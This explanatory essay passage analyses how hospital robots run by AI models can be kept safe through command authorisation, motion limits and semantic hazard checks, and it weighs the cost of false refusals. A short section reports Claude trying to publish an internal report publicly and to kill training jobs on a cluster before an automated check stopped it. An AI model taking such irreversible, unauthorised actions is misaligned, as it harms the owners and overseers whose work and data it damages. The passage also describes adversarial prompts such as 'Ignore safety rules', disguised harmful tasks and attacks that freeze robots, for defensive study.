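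An attacker can exploit the rule by making valid commands impossible to verify, for example by jamming the network. Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge this and propose storing the necessary keys and a recent list of cancelled permissions on site, each with a stated maximum age. With this defence, jamming could still delay the medicine but not disable the scanner.

### A lost network, an expired certificate and a cancelled order

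Suppose the Wi-Fi fails while the hospital robot is driving at 0.6 m/s. Movement commands stop arriving, and within about 100 milliseconds the robot begins its planned exit. It can still verify that the nurse ordered the delivery, because the signed mission is stored on board, but it can't check whether the pharmacist has since cancelled it. He and Yu's gateway relies on its last answer about cancellations for 5 seconds and then refuses everything. The robot could reasonably use an older answer to drive to a safe waiting place, but not to hand over the medicine, which can wait. The hospital should test this by disconnecting all its robots at once, because ten robots parked against a wall might block the way for a bed even if one wouldn't.

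A certificate is a signed statement, valid until a set date, that a key belongs to a particular sender. If the AI server's certificate expires while the arm is holding the box, the robot rejects every later command and has to lower the box by itself, using a procedure that the hospital approved in advance. To avoid this, if the certificate has eight minutes left and the delivery could take twelve, the robot should refuse at the nurses' station, where refusing causes only a short delay. After the certificate expires, the emergency stop button still works, but nobody can start a new delivery until someone renews the certificate.

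If the pharmacist cancels the order, the cancellation takes time to arrive. In He and Yu's tests, the gateway took 2.6 seconds on average, and up to 5.2 seconds, to start rejecting all the affected requests. At 0.6 m/s, the hospital robot would travel 3.1 m in 5.2 seconds. Morrison and Whiteside require operators to state the maximum delay they accept. The robot should also request the latest status just before its gripper opens, and keep holding the box if it gets no answer. If a patient steps in front of the robot while it is pulling over, the safety controller stops it immediately, without checking whether the order is still valid.

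### A difference of degree

Software actions can also be irreversible. Anthropic describes one case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public website instead. In another, Claude tried to shut down programs on a large computing cluster, which would have destroyed unfinished AI training running on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped both actions. If the report had been published, deleting it would not have removed copies other people had made.

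Refusing a software action can also do harm. For example, the first-time payment that aiAuthZ blocked might have been for someone's rent. Software records can be wrong too. He and Yu point out that a cloud provider's report on its own systems may lag behind the latest changes.

Many robot tasks, however, are slow and easy to reverse. If the linen cart waits in an empty storeroom for approval, the hospital loses only time. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) goes further, arguing that one scheme for deciding who may authorise an action can cover both software and hardware. It cites guidance that recommends minimal permissions and human approval for AI agents that control devices.

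That argument is largely right about authority. For both a payment and a delivery, someone has to establish who ordered it, whether they were entitled to, and whether the order is still valid. But those answers don't determine how a robot should behave while it waits for them. That depends more on whether the action can be paused and whether it can be undone than on whether a robot or a program carries it out.

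| Action | Can it pause safely? | Can someone undo it? | Time available for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Yes | Yes, from a backup | Minutes |
| Publishing a confidential report | Yes, until it is public | No | Minutes |
| Linen cart leaving a storeroom | Yes, before it sets off | Yes, by driving back | Minutes |
| Handing medicine to a patient | Yes, while the gripper holds the box | Not once the patient has swallowed it | Seconds |
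| Driving past patients at 1 m/s | Only after braking | Not if it hits someone | About 0.1 s |
| Humanoid taking a step | No | Not if it falls on someone | Milliseconds |

Publishing a report is therefore more like handing over medicine than editing a file. Publishing and handing over medicine can both wait for a person's approval, and should require it.

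## Can limits on motion make an untrusted model safe?

Nobody can yet prove that an AI model will always command a robot safely, but safety controllers, operating limits and emergency stops may make that proof unnecessary. If a small, independent controller keeps the robot within limits that protect people, it may not matter what the model proposes. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) presents this as normal practice in robotics, where engineers rarely assume that a learned system will always behave correctly and often get stronger guarantees by separating a robot's safety from its capability.

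The argument has five premises:

1. Every serious harm involves a breach of some measurable limit, such as a limit on speed, force or distance.
2. The controller measures those quantities reliably.
3. The robot can reach a safe state from every state that the limits permit.
4. Neither the model nor an attacker can change the limits.
5. The robot can still do its job within the limits.

If the first four are true, the controller can prevent every serious harm, even if the model is incompetent or hostile. The fifth matters because a robot can also be made safe by preventing it from doing any useful work.

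### Four models behind the same limits

Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, tested something close to this argument. They connected four AI models in turn to a small wheeled robot through the same command layer. The layer blocked speeds above 1 m/s, turns faster than 1.5 radians (86 degrees) a second, and any robot function not on a list of permitted ones. It returned each blocked command to the model with a reason, so the model could plan again.

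Each model received ten adversarial prompts, such as "Ignore safety rules", ten times. The table also shows how often the models completed ordinary tasks, such as driving between three points.

| Model | Adversarial prompts that led to a blocked command | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 66.8% |

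None of the blocked commands reached the motors. The limits held equally well for the worst and best models, as the argument implies. But like AuthGuard-R's 109 rejections, this result mostly shows that the software makes a simple comparison correctly. The models date from early 2026, so their ranking is out of date.

The limits still let the model choose among very different motions. Cardenas and colleagues told each model to "shake and bake", American slang for hurrying up. Claude turned the robot from side to side, then drove it forward at 0.5 m/s. GPT-5.2 moved it gently back and forth, Gemini drove it in a spiral, and Llama drove it forward for one second. All four stayed within the limits, but a spiral might be a bad idea next to a patient on crutches, and the command layer did not check for that.

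### Harms that break no motion limit

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that every serious harm breaks a measurable limit. The hospital robot could hand a patient the wrong medicine while moving at 0.1 m/s and pressing with only 2 N. It could also leave a knife on a low table within reach of a visitor's child and drive away before anyone got hurt. The safety controller would measure slow, gentle movement in both cases.

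*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides robot safety into three parts. Action safety covers physical constraints such as collisions and joint limits, decision safety covers whether an action makes sense in its context, and human-centred safety covers whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. Motion limits deal with action safety. Kim and colleagues point out that a physical safety filter cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous.

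Some harms occur only after the robot has left. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) calls these consequential hazards. For example, a robot may leave an object where someone could trip over it, or remove a safety barrier. A controller that monitors the robot's movements cannot prevent a fall that happens an hour later in another room.

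*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the best evidence on this gap, pairs tasks that need nearly the same movement but differ in meaning. In one task the robot might push a plug-shaped object into a harmless slot, and in its twin into a power socket. When a harmful task and a harmless one need the same movement, a limit that depends only on motion has to allow both or block both.

Chen and colleagues trained π0, a vision-language-action model, only on safe tasks and ran it on a real Franka arm. In one pair of tasks, the arm had to hand something to a baby, with a soft mannequin as the baby. It completed the safe version in 89% of trials and the dangerous version in 82%. Across five kinds of task, it completed an average of 46.0% of safe trials and 39.6% of dangerous ones.

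A robot can fail at a dangerous task by dropping things, so the lower figure for these tasks isn't evidence of caution. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted how often the robot reached the point just before the harm in simulation, which was 80% of runs for the power socket and 78% for its safe twin. Further training on safe tasks also made the four models they tested better at the dangerous ones.

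### Turning meaning into a limit

Adding more measurable limits can prevent some harms that motion limits miss. A robot can deliver the wrong medicine without breaking a speed limit, but it can detect the error if it scans the box's barcode and compares it with a signed mission, as a design like AuthGuard-R allows. This works when someone has foreseen the harm and a sensor can detect it, but a hospital can't list every object that might hurt a child.

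Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, have an AI model create the limits while the robot is moving. Their system, CORE, would handle a wet-floor sign in the hospital corridor like this:

1. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and outputs rules, for example that the floor is safe but the area around the sign is not.
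2. A second model finds the floor and the sign in the image, and the software adds a margin around the sign.
3. A depth camera places these areas on a grid of the floor. Each cell of the grid counts how often the system has observed it as safe or unsafe.
4. A control barrier function keeps the robot out of cells that are not safe enough.

The estimated probability that a cell is safe is

P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe)

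If the system has observed a cell near the sign as safe 12 times and unsafe 4 times, the estimate is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot has to stay out of that cell.

CORE prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods that did not reason about context. It shows that some safety rules that depend on context can be expressed as distances, which a filter can enforce. But its rules only limit where the robot may go, using the relations "on", "near", "around" and "between". They could keep the hospital robot off a wet floor, but could not stop it from leaving a knife on a table.

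### RoboGuard and SafeGate

Other systems check the task itself. RoboGuard compares the AI model's plan with safety rules that people have written in advance. A separate language model, which the design treats as trusted, works out what each rule means in the current scene. It writes the result in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. Suppose a rule forbids taking dangerous objects to children, the robot can reach a knife, and there is a child in room 101. The result could be

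G ¬(carrying_knife ∧ in_room_101)

where G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". RoboGuard then changes the plan so that it satisfies the formula while departing as little as possible from what the user wanted. In its developers' tests with malicious prompts, the share of unsafe plans that robots carried out fell from 92% to below 2.5%, without a loss of performance on safe plans.

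Obi and colleagues' SafeGate starts by checking the person's command, before any plan exists. A language model looks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the command alone, then in the command given the place, and then in the command given both the place and the person, which makes 12 combinations. It must also list what it does not know, such as whether the person is a child.

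The software matches each hazard to a template, written by a person, that contains the conditions for preventing it. A conventional program with fixed rules then makes the decision:

- It rejects the command if nothing can prevent a severe hazard.
- It refers the command to a person if critical information is missing, or if no template covers a hazard.
- Otherwise it authorises the command and combines the templates into a "task safety contract".

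If a robot is ordered to take hot soup to room 101, the contract might require it to keep the bowl level throughout, check that the patient is awake before letting go, and halt if a hand comes too close to the soup. SafeGate checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves and again at each step.

Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 written commands, with written descriptions of the scene. They compared SafeGate with two rule-based systems, RoboGuard and SELP, and with two general AI models that judged each command directly.

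| System | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 12.0% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% |

SafeGate was clearly the best of the five on this test. But the test had only 100 unsafe commands, and a system that accepts 3% of unsafe commands would still reject all 100 about one time in twenty. SafeGate's team also built the benchmark and wrote the first templates. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old models, and current ones may refuse fewer safe commands.

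The most worrying result is that SafeGate asked a question about only 28.3% of ambiguous commands, although asking was the right response to all of them, and decided the rest without asking. GPT-4o asked about 91.3%. On a hospital ward, ambiguous commands such as "take her the tablets" are probably a much more common problem than openly dangerous orders.

RoboGuard's 39% and its developers' figure of less than 2.5% come from different tests. RoboGuard can block a hazardous task only if its rules cover the hazard, and Obi and colleagues chose many hazards that its rules did not cover. In 30 simulated tasks, all of them hazardous, RoboGuard authorised 28, including every task in which the danger came from missing information or from what the robot left behind. SafeGate blocked all 30, but because none of the tasks was safe, this result does not show whether it would allow safe ones.

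### When the checker is also an AI model

SafeGate's final decision follows fixed rules, but those rules can only act on hazards that a language model has already detected.

Chen and colleagues measured how well a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, could judge their tasks from an image and the instruction.

| Hazard | Dangerous tasks caught | Safe tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
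| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Injury to a person | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge's average detection rate is 77%, but the rate depends on the type of hazard. It missed every property hazard, such as throwing away a wallet. Asking the same model again would probably not help, because its errors are systematic.

A different model used as the checker might have the same blind spot as the robot's main model, which would be another common-cause failure. Kim and colleagues want the checker and the main model to have as little in common as possible, but they acknowledge that AI models from different companies can share training data and design choices.

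Another option is to train the robot's own model to refuse. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the arm starts a dangerous task, backs away and returns to its resting position. On the real arm, the completion rate for dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4% (from 82% to 0% for the baby task), while the rate for safe tasks hardly changed. However, the demonstrations came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in tasks where the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike.

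A hospital could use both a refusal-trained model and a separate gate. If the model carried out 0.4% of dangerous tasks and the gate missed 3%, the two together would let through 0.012% if their errors were unrelated, but still 0.4% if the gate missed every task the model should have refused but didn't. Only testing the two together would show which figure is closer to the real rate.

### Can the controller measure what matters?

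Certified sensors can measure wheel speed and detect nearby objects with a known failure rate. Designers can manage errors in distance by allowing a large enough margin. The objection to the second premise is that there are no certified sensors for many other things that matter in an open building, such as whether a floor is slippery or a person is frail.

Repeated measurements help less than they seem to, because the same problem can affect several in a row. Suppose a camera system detects a wet-floor sign in 90% of images. If its misses were independent, it would miss the sign in five consecutive images only once in 100,000 attempts. But glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next four too.

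Ravichandran and colleagues account for this in CORE's safety guarantee. They reserve part of the acceptable risk for scenes in which the system never detects the hazard, and assume a cautious detection rate for the rest. The guarantee is therefore a probability across many environments, and it depends on the accuracy of those two estimates. This is a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty, but the guarantee is much weaker than one a designer can give for a speed limit.

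The premise therefore holds for a short list of physical quantities. Each added limit that depends on recognising what something is makes the list longer and the measurements less reliable.

### A safe state from every permitted state

Many robot designs assume that stopping is always safe. In Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, a rule-based check allows a move of distance d only if

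l(θ) − |d| ≥ d_min

for every direction θ within a set angle of the robot's path, where l(θ) is the laser scanner's distance reading in that direction and d_min is the required margin. For a move of 0.5 m with a margin of 0.3 m, every reading has to be at least 0.8 m. The check lets the robot turn or stop at any time, because Zhang and colleagues consider both inherently safe.

That is reasonable for a small, round robot without an arm. But if the hospital robot turned at 1.5 radians a second with its hand 0.8 m from its centre, the hand would move at 1.2 m/s, faster than the robot is allowed to drive. A humanoid may also fall if it stops mid-step.

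Whether it is safe to stop a robot also depends on what it is holding. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its hand. SafeGate could have the same problem because it rejects all further actions once its monitor has halted the robot. This prevents an untrusted model from overriding the halt, but also prevents the robot from putting the pan down.

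Kim and colleagues propose that a robot carrying a hot pan keep a larger distance from a child, such as 1.0 m instead of 0.3 m. The robot slows down, goes around the child and puts the pan down farther away. The software rejects the plan only if the robot can't keep that distance.

People can also make the robot's position unsafe while it stands still. CORE's guarantee assumes that new information never reclassifies the robot's current position as unsafe. If a cleaner puts a wet-floor sign next to the hospital robot, that assumption fails, and the robot needs a permitted way out of an area that is now off limits.

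Designers can make this premise true by counting the robot's load and surroundings as part of its state and permitting only states with a tested exit. The hospital robot, for example, might be allowed to pick up hot soup only when there is a clear surface nearby to put it down on. These restrictions reduce what the robot can do.

### Can anyone change the limits?

Separate hardware and a physical key block most attempts to alter stored safety settings. The command layer needs protection too. Like aiAuthZ's gateway, it controls only what passes through it, and there is often more than one way to move a robot. A model might find a second command channel, call an unchecked function or change a parameter that raises the speed. On their wheeled robot, Cardenas and colleagues blocked parameter changes and allowed only one channel for speed commands and one for navigation goals.

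Checks on meaning are harder to protect because an attacker can change the outcome without changing any settings. If someone puts a saline label on a bottle of disinfectant, the language model may find no chemical hazard, and the robot will get a contract suitable for saline. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) also warns that attackers can disguise harmful tasks so that AI models controlling robots accept them.

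The best reply is to apply the strictest-limit rule here too, so that a fooled language model can't loosen the fixed limits. But those limits would not stop the robot from delivering the disinfectant.

### What caution costs

SafeGate wrongly blocked 6 of 83 safe commands, or about 7%. At that rate, it would wrongly block three or four deliveries a day if the hospital robot makes 50. With GPT-4o as the judge, the number would be 24.

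False refusals also make correct ones harder to recognise. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the gate blocks every dangerous command but also 7% of safe ones. It would produce about 70 false refusals for every correct one. Nurses would learn that most refusals are mistakes, and they might override a correct one.

Adding more checks blocks more safe commands. If three checks each wrongly block 7% of safe commands and their errors are unrelated, together they block about 20%. Kim and colleagues call this stacked conservatism. They suggest that the check on meaning should approve a plan provided the motion filter can keep the required distance, instead of applying its own strictest rule.

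Low speed also delays the robot's work. A 40 m corridor takes the hospital robot 50 seconds at 0.8 m/s and 160 seconds at its contact setting of 0.25 m/s. With people nearby the whole way, 50 round trips would take about three extra hours a day. Motion filters can also keep a robot from finishing its work, as with the arm that completed 5% of its tasks.

Some of the lost time comes from how the AI model reacts to being blocked. In Cardenas and colleagues' tests, 19% of failures on ordinary tasks were loops in which the model kept resending the same blocked command, because the software didn't limit retries. The figure was 4% for Claude and 31% for Llama. Telling the model its limits in advance helped a little. Under the same enforcement, 9% of adversarial prompts led to a blocked command when GPT-5.2 knew the speed limits, compared with 12% when it didn't. It also completed slightly more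 ordinary tasks when it knew the limits.

An attacker can also exploit the robot's caution. Li and colleagues' survey includes attacks that freeze a robot, and Zhang and colleagues describe false messages such as "Obstacle detected" that could misdirect one. On the ward, someone could tape a printed wet-floor sign to the wall. Even with its motion limits working correctly, a robot with a system like CORE might then stay out of the corridor and fail to deliver medicine until a nurse took the sign down.

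In practice, the hospital can make sure that a stopped robot is only an inconvenience. If the robot doesn't deliver the medicine to room 101, a nurse can carry it there. This backup no longer works if the hospital has cut its staff because it has robots, or if only the robot can get an urgent drug to a patient in time.

### Which harms the argument covers

Limits on motion can make it reasonably safe to stand next to a robot controlled by an untrusted AI model, but not to accept medicine from it.

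| Harm | Do motion limits prevent it? | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot hits or crushes someone | Mostly, if the sensors and brakes work | Tests on the ward |
| The robot enters the MRI room | Yes, if it knows where it is | A door the robot can't open |
| The robot freezes while holding hot soup | No, a limit may cause it | A planned exit |
| The robot delivers the wrong box | No | A signed mission and a barcode scan |
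| The robot leaves a knife near a child | No | A model that refuses and a separate check on meaning |
| The robot delivers a drug the doctor prescribed by mistake | No | A pharmacist or doctor |
| The robot wrongly refuses an urgent delivery | No | Fewer false refusals and a nurse who can step in |

When people can describe a harm in advance and a simple sensor can detect it, the hospital should set a fixed rule against it. The best example is the barcode scan, which requires no judgement from an AI model and works even if the model commands the robot to deliver the wrong item.

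Preventing harms that depend on common sense, such as the knife, requires a better model and a better check on meaning. Both have improved quickly, but their published results come from short lists of hazards, and neither has a failure rate that a designer could compare with the safety controller's. The hospital can rely on them less by giving the robot a narrow job, such as carrying only sealed medicine boxes, with no permission to pick up a knife.

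Other decisions need a person because the robot lacks the facts or the authority to decide. For example, a pharmacist may know that a patient's kidneys are failing and that the usual dose would be dangerous. If that information is not in the mission or the robot's records, the robot will still deliver the dose, even if its model follows instructions exactly and its motion limits work perfectly.
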